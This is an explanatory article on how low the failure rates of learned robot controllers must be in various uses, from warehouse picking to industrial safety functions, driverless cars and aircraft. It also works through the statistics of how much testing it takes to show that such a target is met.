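# How much data and testing learned robot controllers need to reach a reliability target

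## What is a reliability target for a learned robot controller?

A reliability target is the highest failure rate that a builder, customer or regulator permits for a machine in a stated use. Examples are "no more than one dropped part in ten thousand" and "no more than one injury in a hundred million hours". Engineers have long set such targets for bolts, relays and aircraft parts and designed to meet them, but this practice is hard to apply to robots that learn their behaviour from data.

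A learned controller, or policy, is a program that turns sensor readings into robot actions. It is usually a neural network, and its developers fit it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the controller selects a movement, and the motors carry it out. The movement changes the scene, and the cycle repeats with new readings. The physical result is what counts. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that has closed, which does not by itself confirm that it holds the mug.

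### Two ways to train a controller

In imitation learning, people first record demonstrations, examples of the task done correctly, often by steering the robot remotely. The plainest version is behaviour cloning. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets it out, the training data are pairs of a state *s* (what the robot senses) and an action *a* (what the expert did there). Training adjusts the parameters of the network π to make the average mismatch small:

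minimise (1/N) Σ loss(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Training loss is averaged over states that the expert visited, so a low loss does not guarantee a low failure rate. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, to a state that few demonstrations cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, names these compounding errors among the main reasons learned policies fail outside the laboratory.

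Reinforcement learning trains a robot with a reward instead of an expert's demonstrations. The designer writes the reward, say one point when a plug sits fully in its socket; the robot tries things, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Somebody has to write a reward that captures the job, and the robot makes its mistakes on real equipment unless it practises in simulation. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives both as reasons to prefer cloning. It also cites work in which robots trained on a combination of earlier data, practice and human corrections reached near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one or two hours of real-world training. "Near-perfect" could mean 99% or 99.999%, and most of the difficulty in reaching a reliability target is in getting from the first to the second.

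### Why the design does not give the failure rate

An engineer who designs a bolted joint knows the load and can roughly set how often such joints will break by choosing the steel and the diameter. A relay maker can run a few hundred identical relays until they fail and publish the mean time to failure. Software designers have very little ability to choose or predict reliability in these ways, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it often does a job that no earlier product did, so past designs offer little guidance. It also lacks continuity. A bolt that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on an input between them.

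Neural networks are smoother functions than most programs, but this helps less than one would hope. Agia reports that the most capable manipulation policies are still highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting and to the wording of an instruction, and that their designers may be unable to foresee some of the resulting failures. The demonstrations also do not provide a specification for checking the network. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, so a recording of a car turning right at a junction does not establish what the driver was trying to achieve.

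IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time when hardware degrades. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing or procedures removes it. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, discusses the exact wording. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues from this distinction that methods built for random hardware failures do not apply to software, and still less to learned models. Khlaaf also argues that measuring software safety with these methods is infeasible and draws attention away from the design faults that cause failures.

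Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had decades earlier given a respectable answer to this argument, which at full strength would make a failure rate for a learned controller almost meaningless. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they wrote that software does not wear out and is in one sense simply correct or incorrect, but its failures are random because it receives an unpredictable stream of inputs, some of which trigger the fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise treats a sign-detecting network as deterministic and defines its failure probability as the long-run share of randomly drawn images that it gets wrong.

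This answers half of Khlaaf's objection. A failure rate defined over inputs is meaningful, but it only measures how often the controller fails and doesn't explain why. The rate also depends on both the controller and its surroundings, so it changes when the robot moves to a different warehouse, even though the network's weights stay the same.

### Which failures, and where

Stating a failure rate requires deciding what counts as a failure. A task failure is any trial in which the robot does not complete the job. A dangerous failure is one that can injure someone or cause serious damage. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered cables in electric motors on a production line. The robot had two task failures in 324 operations, neither of them dangerous. In both, the software registered a successful insertion too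 early and the cable later came loose.

A robot can also meet its task target while missing its safety target. Khlaaf gives two requirements for a driverless car: it must get into the proper lane for a coming turn, and it must never cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can meet the first by violating the second, and the completed turn would still count as a success. The "success rate" in a robotics paper is usually a count of completed jobs like this, so a safety target needs a separate count of violations. How many violations are acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds this link between severity and permitted frequency in both aviation and the process industry, though the figures differ by industry.

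Either rate holds only within an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks that the makers intend the robot for. The idea comes from automated driving. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same computer operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

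Any domain of interest has a long tail of kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a robot meets. Ordinary software has a similar long tail of faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault is not worth worrying about, but a program with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year, nearly always for a new reason.

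### From trials to hours

Engineers count reliability in nines. A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 99% to 99.9% success. Researchers mostly report success per trial, while the owner of a production line wants to know how often somebody will have to walk over and fix something. The conversion is a multiplication:

failures per hour = trials per hour × probability of failure per trial

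For a robot that does 300 cycles an hour it gives the following.

| Success per cycle | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 3.3 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 33 hours |
| 99.999% | 0.003 | 333 hours, or two weeks without a break |

So a 99% success rate means an interruption every twenty minutes, though it sounds excellent in a paper. The motor robot worked more slowly, and its run lasted about 5 hours 10 minutes. It failed twice, which is once per 162 operations, once per 54 motors, or once every 2 hours 35 minutes. The rate per operation sounds much better than the rate over time, although both describe the same run.

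The right unit for a reliability target depends on how the harm arises. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per unit of time for a system that continuously controls something hazardous, and failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system that acts only when called on. For flight controls they suggest failures per flight, because the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. Changing the unit can greatly change the number. Butler and Finelli give the example of a control program that handles ten inputs a second and is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. This is equivalent to a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

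### How steps compound

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and the whole job is less reliable than any single step. In an example from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), a job has fifty steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

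A robot that notices its mistakes can do better. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at the first try, *d* the chance that the robot detects a failure, and *r* the chance that it then puts things right. The step's effective success rate is

p + (1 − p) × d × r

With *p* = 0.98, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, this gives 99.44% per step and about 76% for the fifty-step job. Raising *p* to 0.99 with no recovery gives only 61% for the job. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and they assume that a recovery leaves no hidden damage and that steps do not interfere with each other. Agia disputes the second assumption, arguing that behaviours that are reliable alone often fail in sequence because the way one step ends can make a later one impossible. For example, a grip that works well for lifting a box may leave the fingers in the way of the shelf.

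### The simple model, and how robots break it

Nearly all reliability arithmetic starts from two assumptions. Trials are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next, and the failure probability *p* stays constant. The chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where the approximation holds for small *p*. Take the robot with 99.99% success again. In an eight-hour shift it does 2,400 cycles, and the chance that at least one fails is about 21%. "Once in 33 hours" is an average and not a timetable: more than a third of all 33-hour stretches would pass with no failure at all.

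Real robots fit neither assumption well. The biggest problem is that failures can share a cause. If a camera is a few millimetres out of place, every grasp that day is worse, so failures cluster. Failures can also be correlated within a single event. Suppose a network misses a sign in 1% of images. If it saw ten independent images of the sign, it would miss the sign in all of them once in 10²⁰ cases. With ten nearly identical frames from one approach, that may happen in close to 1% of cases, because a deterministic network that fails on the first frame will probably fail on the rest.

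Even for electronic parts, a constant failure rate describes only the middle of life. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high, falls to a low plateau and climbs again as parts wear out. In a robot, fingertip pads also wear, motors warm up and mounts loosen, and the Shanghai monograph notes that each of these changes can make the same command produce a different contact. The robot's surroundings change too, with new packaging, different seasonal light or a rearranged shelf.

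How much this matters has to be measured for each test. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a small study of a robot arm placing a cube in a tray, offers mixed evidence. One failure did not predict another, which is consistent with independent attempts. But five of the six human interventions under one of its two conditions fell in a single session, and the experimenters had to re-seat a wrist link partway through the study. If the session is the unit of evidence, the study had five data points rather than several dozen. With three sessions under one condition and two under the other, even a perfect separation between them gives a p-value of 0.1, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

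Test procedures can hide or expose such effects. When a person tidies the scene before every trial, the robot never has to start from the state its last attempt left behind. *Habilis-β* (2026) instead typically runs the robot for an hour at a time, resets the scene only when necessary, and counts every human intervention, so that the results reflect gradual drift and stuck states.

### Being reliable, showing it, and paying for it

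A robot's true failure rate can differ from the rate its makers can demonstrate, so a robot may meet its reliability target before anyone has run enough trials to show it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis on humanoids that open doors, reports no failures in its repeated-run tests but states that the system is not 100% reliable. Twenty successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and the number of trials needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls.

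Informed people seem to disagree about how much work it takes to lower the failure rate. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that progress there was a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his five years had covered two or three of them. Littlewood and Strigini found a steeper increase when they followed the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the system's estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold while its total running time rose almost twelvefold, because the common faults surfaced first and the remaining ones were rare. If that trend continued, a full nine, meaning a tenfold drop in the failure rate, would take roughly eighty times the running time. Both accounts may be right, since Karpathy was counting effort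 and Littlewood and Strigini were counting hours on the machine.

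## How low must the failure rate be in different uses?

How reliable a robot must be depends on the consequences of a failure and who bears them. The table below covers uses from warehouse picking to airliners. Its failure rates are converted to a common unit based on a picking robot that does 300 cycles an hour and a car that averages 30 miles an hour.

| Use | Event counted | Target or observed rate | Events per hour | Who set it, and on what reasoning |
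|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and packing | Task failure | 0.1% to 3% of trials | 0.3 to 9 | Buyers: the robot must save more than its failures cost |
| Industrial robot, emergency stop | Stop function fails dangerously | PL c or SIL 1 | below 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) or 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | ISO: a ranking of hazards |
| Industrial robot, protective stop | Stop function fails dangerously | PL d or SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | ISO: a ranking of hazards |
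| Human driving, US | Injury | about 75 per 100 million miles (2023) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Nobody: an observed rate |
| Human driving, US | Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles (2025) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Nobody: an observed rate |
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Death | 10⁻⁷ per hour, as an indication | 10⁻⁷ | European Commission: accident data for comparable transport |
| Civil aircraft | One type of catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | Aviation authorities: a share of a tenth of the past accident rate |

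### Picking and packing

No regulator limits how often a robot may drop a parcel, so the buyer's sums decide. The robotics blog post It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* puts the success rate needed for most useful work at 97% to 99.9% or higher. That is the blogger's own estimate, with no customer's contract behind it, but simple arithmetic lands in the same region. If each success saves the owner an amount *s* and each failure costs *c*, the robot breaks even when

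failure probability = s / (s + c)

Suppose a successful pick saves 5 cents. If a failure takes two minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1, and the robot breaks even at about 95% success. If a failure jams the line and costs $50, the robot breaks even only at 99.9%. A robot with a given failure rate can therefore be worth buying for one warehouse but not for another. The blogger's example from industry is a Xiaomi robot that fits self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. The blogger considers 98% borderline for production, provided that retries can deal with the remaining failures.

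### Machine safety functions

Factory safety targets apply to safety functions, the parts of a control system that protect people, for example by stopping the arm when somebody opens a gate. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and the machinery standard ISO 13849 grades them by performance level (PL). The bands for functions in continuous or frequent use are as follows.

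| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

Under ISO 13849 an engineer can choose the level by asking whether the injury could be serious or permanent, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A serious injury with frequent exposure leads to PL d if people have a fair chance of escape and PL e if they don't. This method ranks hazards coarsely and does not start from an agreed number of injuries.

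Until 2025 the standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, generally required PL d with hardware that keeps the safety function working after any single fault. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and lists a default level for each function. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, which a light curtain or a gate switch can trigger, and for the function that limits the arm's speed to 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1, presumably because it helps only after a person has noticed the danger and pressed the button. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. A designer may depart from the defaults but must then do a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork.

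*The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), published by the automation company KEBA while the new edition of the standard was still a draft, describes one way to comply as SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit is one dangerous failure in 2.3 million hours, or about 260 years of continuous running.

For robots that work beside people without a fence, ISO 10218 also limits the force and pressure of any contact. These limits make collisions less severe but don't restrict how often they happen, so a robot that often bumps into people can still meet them if each contact is gentle enough.

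### Civil aircraft

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure comes from the guidance that American and European authorities publish with their rule 25.1309 for large aeroplanes. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, so the authorities decided that system failures should cause at most one catastrophe per ten million flight hours in total. They then arbitrarily assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

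The famous number applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the aircraft's systems as a whole is a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli describe the historical requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. They call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours, and they class its reliability as low if it fails more than once in a thousand hours, as every picking robot in the table does.

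### Why 99.9% and 10⁻⁷ are not on one scale

A picking robot with 99.9% success fails 0.3 times an hour, while a safety function at the strict end of PL d fails dangerously once in ten million hours. These rates can't be meaningfully compared, because the first covers dropped parcels and the second covers stops that would not work. Their ratio of three million, or six and a half nines, therefore doesn't measure how far learned robots are from being reliable enough for safety work.

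A proper comparison needs the link between them:

dangerous failures per hour = task failures per hour × share that are dangerous + dangerous events during successful tasks

Without other protection, the robot that fails 0.3 times an hour would meet the 10⁻⁷ limit only if fewer than one in three million of its task failures were dangerous and it never endangered anyone during successful tasks. The share of failures that are dangerous can't be calculated from a success rate, because it depends on the robot's strength and speed, what it carries and who stands nearby. It may be close to zero for a small arm packing socks.

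Improving one rate can also worsen the other. A robot that stops whenever its sensor readings are uncertain will rarely hurt anyone but will finish fewer jobs. A driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes, has the same trade-off. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, work through a made-up log of 50,000 monitor decisions in which the only errors are two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A cruder log would record only "four failures". They prove bounds on how confident an assessor can be from either log, and find that the cruder one can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

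A failed protective stop can injure someone only if a person is near the arm, whereas human driving statistics count actual injuries and deaths. The table's middle rows therefore don't show that an industrial robot is about as deadly as a car, even though the rates are similar (about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for a protective stop, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for road deaths).

### The number seldom belongs to the learned part

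None of these figures is a permitted failure rate for a neural network. The PL and SIL bands apply to a whole safety function, from sensor through logic to the motor's power supply, and engineers calculate the function's failure rate from the random failure rates of its hardware. For software, the same standards prescribe methods of specification, review and testing that become stricter as the level rises, and aviation does the same. A program can therefore be part of a SIL 2 function without anyone having measured how often it fails, which is consistent with Khlaaf's objection to applying hardware statistics to software.

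ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has the same structure. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and the resulting integrity level determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard deals with malfunctions, but a learned component can cause a crash without any malfunction. For example, the network might classify a pedestrian under a large umbrella as a bush even though the camera and computer are working correctly.

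ISO 21448 covers this gap by addressing "functional insufficiencies", cases where a function works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. It calls for measures in design, in testing and after release, and leaves the manufacturer to define and justify how much remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components and gives guidance on building the safety argument for them. Neither document sets a universal error rate for tasks such as pedestrian detection. The manufacturer has to derive one from the vehicle's target, which requires assumptions about how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision.

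### As safe as which human?

Driverless cars have no fence around them, so regulators compare them with the drivers they replace. The average for human drivers depends on the period and on which deaths are counted. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death in 91 million miles. The rate was 1.19 in 2024, so a car that matched that year's average driver would have been 8% worse than the average a year later. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though rates are usually lower in the first months of a year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate of 1.12 for January to June, partly because the council also counts deaths off public roads and deaths long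 after the crash.

Many people think the average is the wrong standard because it includes drunk, speeding and exhausted drivers. About three in ten US road deaths occur in crashes with a drunk driver. Drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, so leaving out those crashes lowers the benchmark from 1.10 to roughly 0.8. A sober, rested driver who keeps to the speed limit would have an even lower rate.

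The United Nations' draft rules require automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. No agency publishes a crash rate for such a driver. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this level. They could compare the system with a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly. This approach is practical, but two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with cars that perform quite differently.

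The EU has come closer to setting a numerical limit. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers approval of fully automated vehicles, suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and allowed manufacturers to use other measures. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the average US rate.

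The argument for a lower bar is that people keep dying in crashes while regulators wait for safer cars. If driverless cars took over a tenth of US miles with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, they would save about 730 lives a year, based on the 2025 toll of about 36,600 deaths. A regulator who waited for a car ten times safer would forgo those savings in the meantime, unless the higher bar made the better car arrive sooner.

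Some people object to that argument because it adds everyone's risk together. Imagine a region where human drivers kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and where driverless cars would kill 300 and 250. Total deaths would fall by 45%, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would rise by 25%. Judged by total harm, the change is clearly good, but the pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to it, and most of the benefit goes to people inside the cars. A rule that no group may end up worse off would block this fleet, and 450 more people would die each year. A compromise is to require a lower total and also cap the increase for any one group, though someone must still choose the cap. Applying a rule to each group also takes more evidence, because each group suffers only a fraction of the crashes.

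Advocates of public transport reject human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than people do but still calls the human standard unlivable. It cites transport researcher Todd Litman's estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also makes the strong point that collision counts leave out other harm, such as when driverless cars block ambulances or pass school buses.

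### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Much of this law is unfinished. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN vehicle forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The UN Regulation among them, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

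In the EU, the Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets no maximum failure rate for learned components. Instead, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component that performs its safety function through machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is disputed whether this includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Intertek argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that it may, though the company sells certification and would gain from a broad reading. Official guidance could settle the matter, but IBF Solutions reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that in October 2026 the drafting group had still not fully approved its text on AI safety functions.

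A July 2026 amendment took machines out of most of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also redefines "safety component" for the AI Act. AI that serves only automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller's legal status can therefore depend on the equipment around it. A learned picking controller would probably fall outside the definition if it worked behind a fence with a working gate switch, but might not if it worked in an open aisle.

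Balancing robots are a harder case because the usual response to a dangerous fault is to cut the power, and a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto somebody. Safety therefore depends on the balance controller. If that controller is learned, it is difficult to keep the learned part that does the job separate from a conventional part that keeps people safe. ISO 25785-1, still a committee draft in June 2026, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

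## How much testing does it take to show that a target is met?

The most direct way to check a failure rate is to run the robot in realistic conditions and count its failures. In the simplest such test, the robot passes only if it never fails. This test also needs the fewest trials, so it sets a lower limit on the amount of testing required.

### The failure-free test

Suppose a customer permits a failure rate of F per trial, so the robot must succeed with probability at least R = 1 − F. A robot that only just meets this target gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be small, because a slightly worse robot would have almost the same chance of passing by luck. For a confidence level C, the condition is

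Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

and taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence this comes to 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula shrinks to

n ≈ 3 / F

The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which lowers the number to 0.7.

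The 95% confidence level is the chance that the test rejects a controller that just misses the target, not the chance that a controller that passes meets it. If a hundred teams submit controllers that all just miss the 1% target, about five will pass the 299-trial test, and none of those five will meet the target.

The table applies the formula at 95% confidence. It assumes that robots run around the clock and, in the first three rows, do 300 trials an hour.

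| Permitted failure rate | Failure-free test | 10 robots | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 299 trials | 6 minutes | under a minute | under a minute |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 2,995 trials | 1 hour | under a minute | under a minute |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 29,956 trials | 10 hours | 6 minutes | under a minute |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 robot-years) | 3.4 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
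| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (342 robot-years) | 34 years | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,420 robot-years) | 342 years | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,200 robot-years) | 3,420 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 robot-years) | 34,200 years | 342 years | 3.4 years |

A warehouse can therefore check a picking robot's task target in a day or two. A small fleet cannot check targets for injuries and deaths, which are harder to check than the last column suggests. If 100,000 robots run for three hours each, no gripper pad has time to wear out, and robots working in identical cells mostly encounter the same few situations.

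### What counts as a trial

Robot trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. To show that a hand can grasp 99% of the objects in a warehouse, a tester needs to pick 299 of them at random and see the hand grasp every one. Ten successful grasps on each of 30 objects make 300 trials, but show only that the hand can grasp about 90% of objects.

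Laboratories seldom run tests this long. The TRI LBM Team, one of the field's more careful groups, runs 50 trials on real hardware for each task, controller and condition, according to the same review. Even if all 50 succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, by the calculation in *Physical AI*, so a perfect score doesn't quite establish a 95% success rate.

Comparing two controllers also takes many trials. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per controller. Many published improvements are smaller than 10 percentage points and are based on far fewer trials, and the TRI team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

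### When failures occur

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the target, but the tester then needs more successes to show that the target is met. The usual method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would be just unlikely enough to rule out luck as the explanation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to learned controllers in simulation, with a target of at most 5% failures and a confidence level of 90%.

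| Failures seen | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small test and adding trials as long as a pass still looks feasible. Doing this without correcting for the extensions breaks the guarantee. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing the 45-trial test. If the tester responds to one failure by extending the test to 77 trials, and to a second by extending it to 105, the chance of a pass rises to almost 18%, because each extension gives a bad controller another chance to pass. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because they provide bounds that hold whenever the tester chooses to stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which proposes a way to certify software, uses one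 and finds that it raises the number of samples by only a small factor.

The failure-free test also rejects many good robots. At 95% confidence, a robot with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the permitted one. Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In an example from *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), a 7,780-mile vehicle test that allows one failure has a consumer's risk of 10% but a producer's risk of 58%.

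A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a robot that meets the target. Its length depends mostly on how far the robot's true failure rate is below the target. The next table gives the test length needed to show with 95% confidence that the target is met, while giving such a robot an 80% chance of passing.

| True failure rate, as a share of the target | Test length, as a multiple of 1/target | Failures allowed |
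|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 19 | 12 |
| 80% | about 140 | about 120 |
| 95% | about 2,400 | about 2,350 |

A picking robot has a target of no more than one failure in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, showing that it meets the target takes about 4,700 trials, or 16 hours at 300 trials an hour. If its true rate is eight in 10,000, it takes about 140,000 trials, or 19 days. Improving the robot may take less work than proving that a marginal one is good enough.

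### Driving to safety

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of arithmetic to driverless cars. They took the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to support three claims. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
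|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

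The 275 million miles come from the failure-free formula. The injury and crash figures in the same row also assume that the car never injures anyone or crashes during the test, so the test is harder to pass than those distances suggest. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause, on average, three of the events being counted over each distance.

Measuring a rate takes more driving because the car has to fail often enough for the count to be precise. With *x* failures, the relative margin of error is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires

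x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures

At the human death rate, it takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe 96 deaths. The method requires the same number of deaths however safe the car is, so a car that is ten times safer must be driven ten times as far, and the method becomes less practical as the technology improves.

To show that a car is safer than human drivers, a tester has to measure the gap between two rates. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

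n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The number z₁ sets the protection against approving a car that is no better than a human (1.645 for 95% confidence), and z₂ sets the chance that a better car passes. This chance is the test's statistical power. The gap appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the distance.

For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock at first leave out z₂ and get 5 billion miles. At that distance, a car that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842 and the distance rises to 11.3 billion miles. The formula uses an approximation that slightly underestimates the distance, and an exact calculation gives about 13 billion miles. For a car that is 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock's figure is 215 billion miles, which would take their fleet nearly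 10,000 years.

They call even these results optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as fixed and known. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police reports miss many injuries and minor crashes. A regulator could shorten the test by requiring only that cars be "not much worse than humans". If the cars were in fact better than humans, their rate would be further below the limit, and it would take fewer miles to show that they met it.

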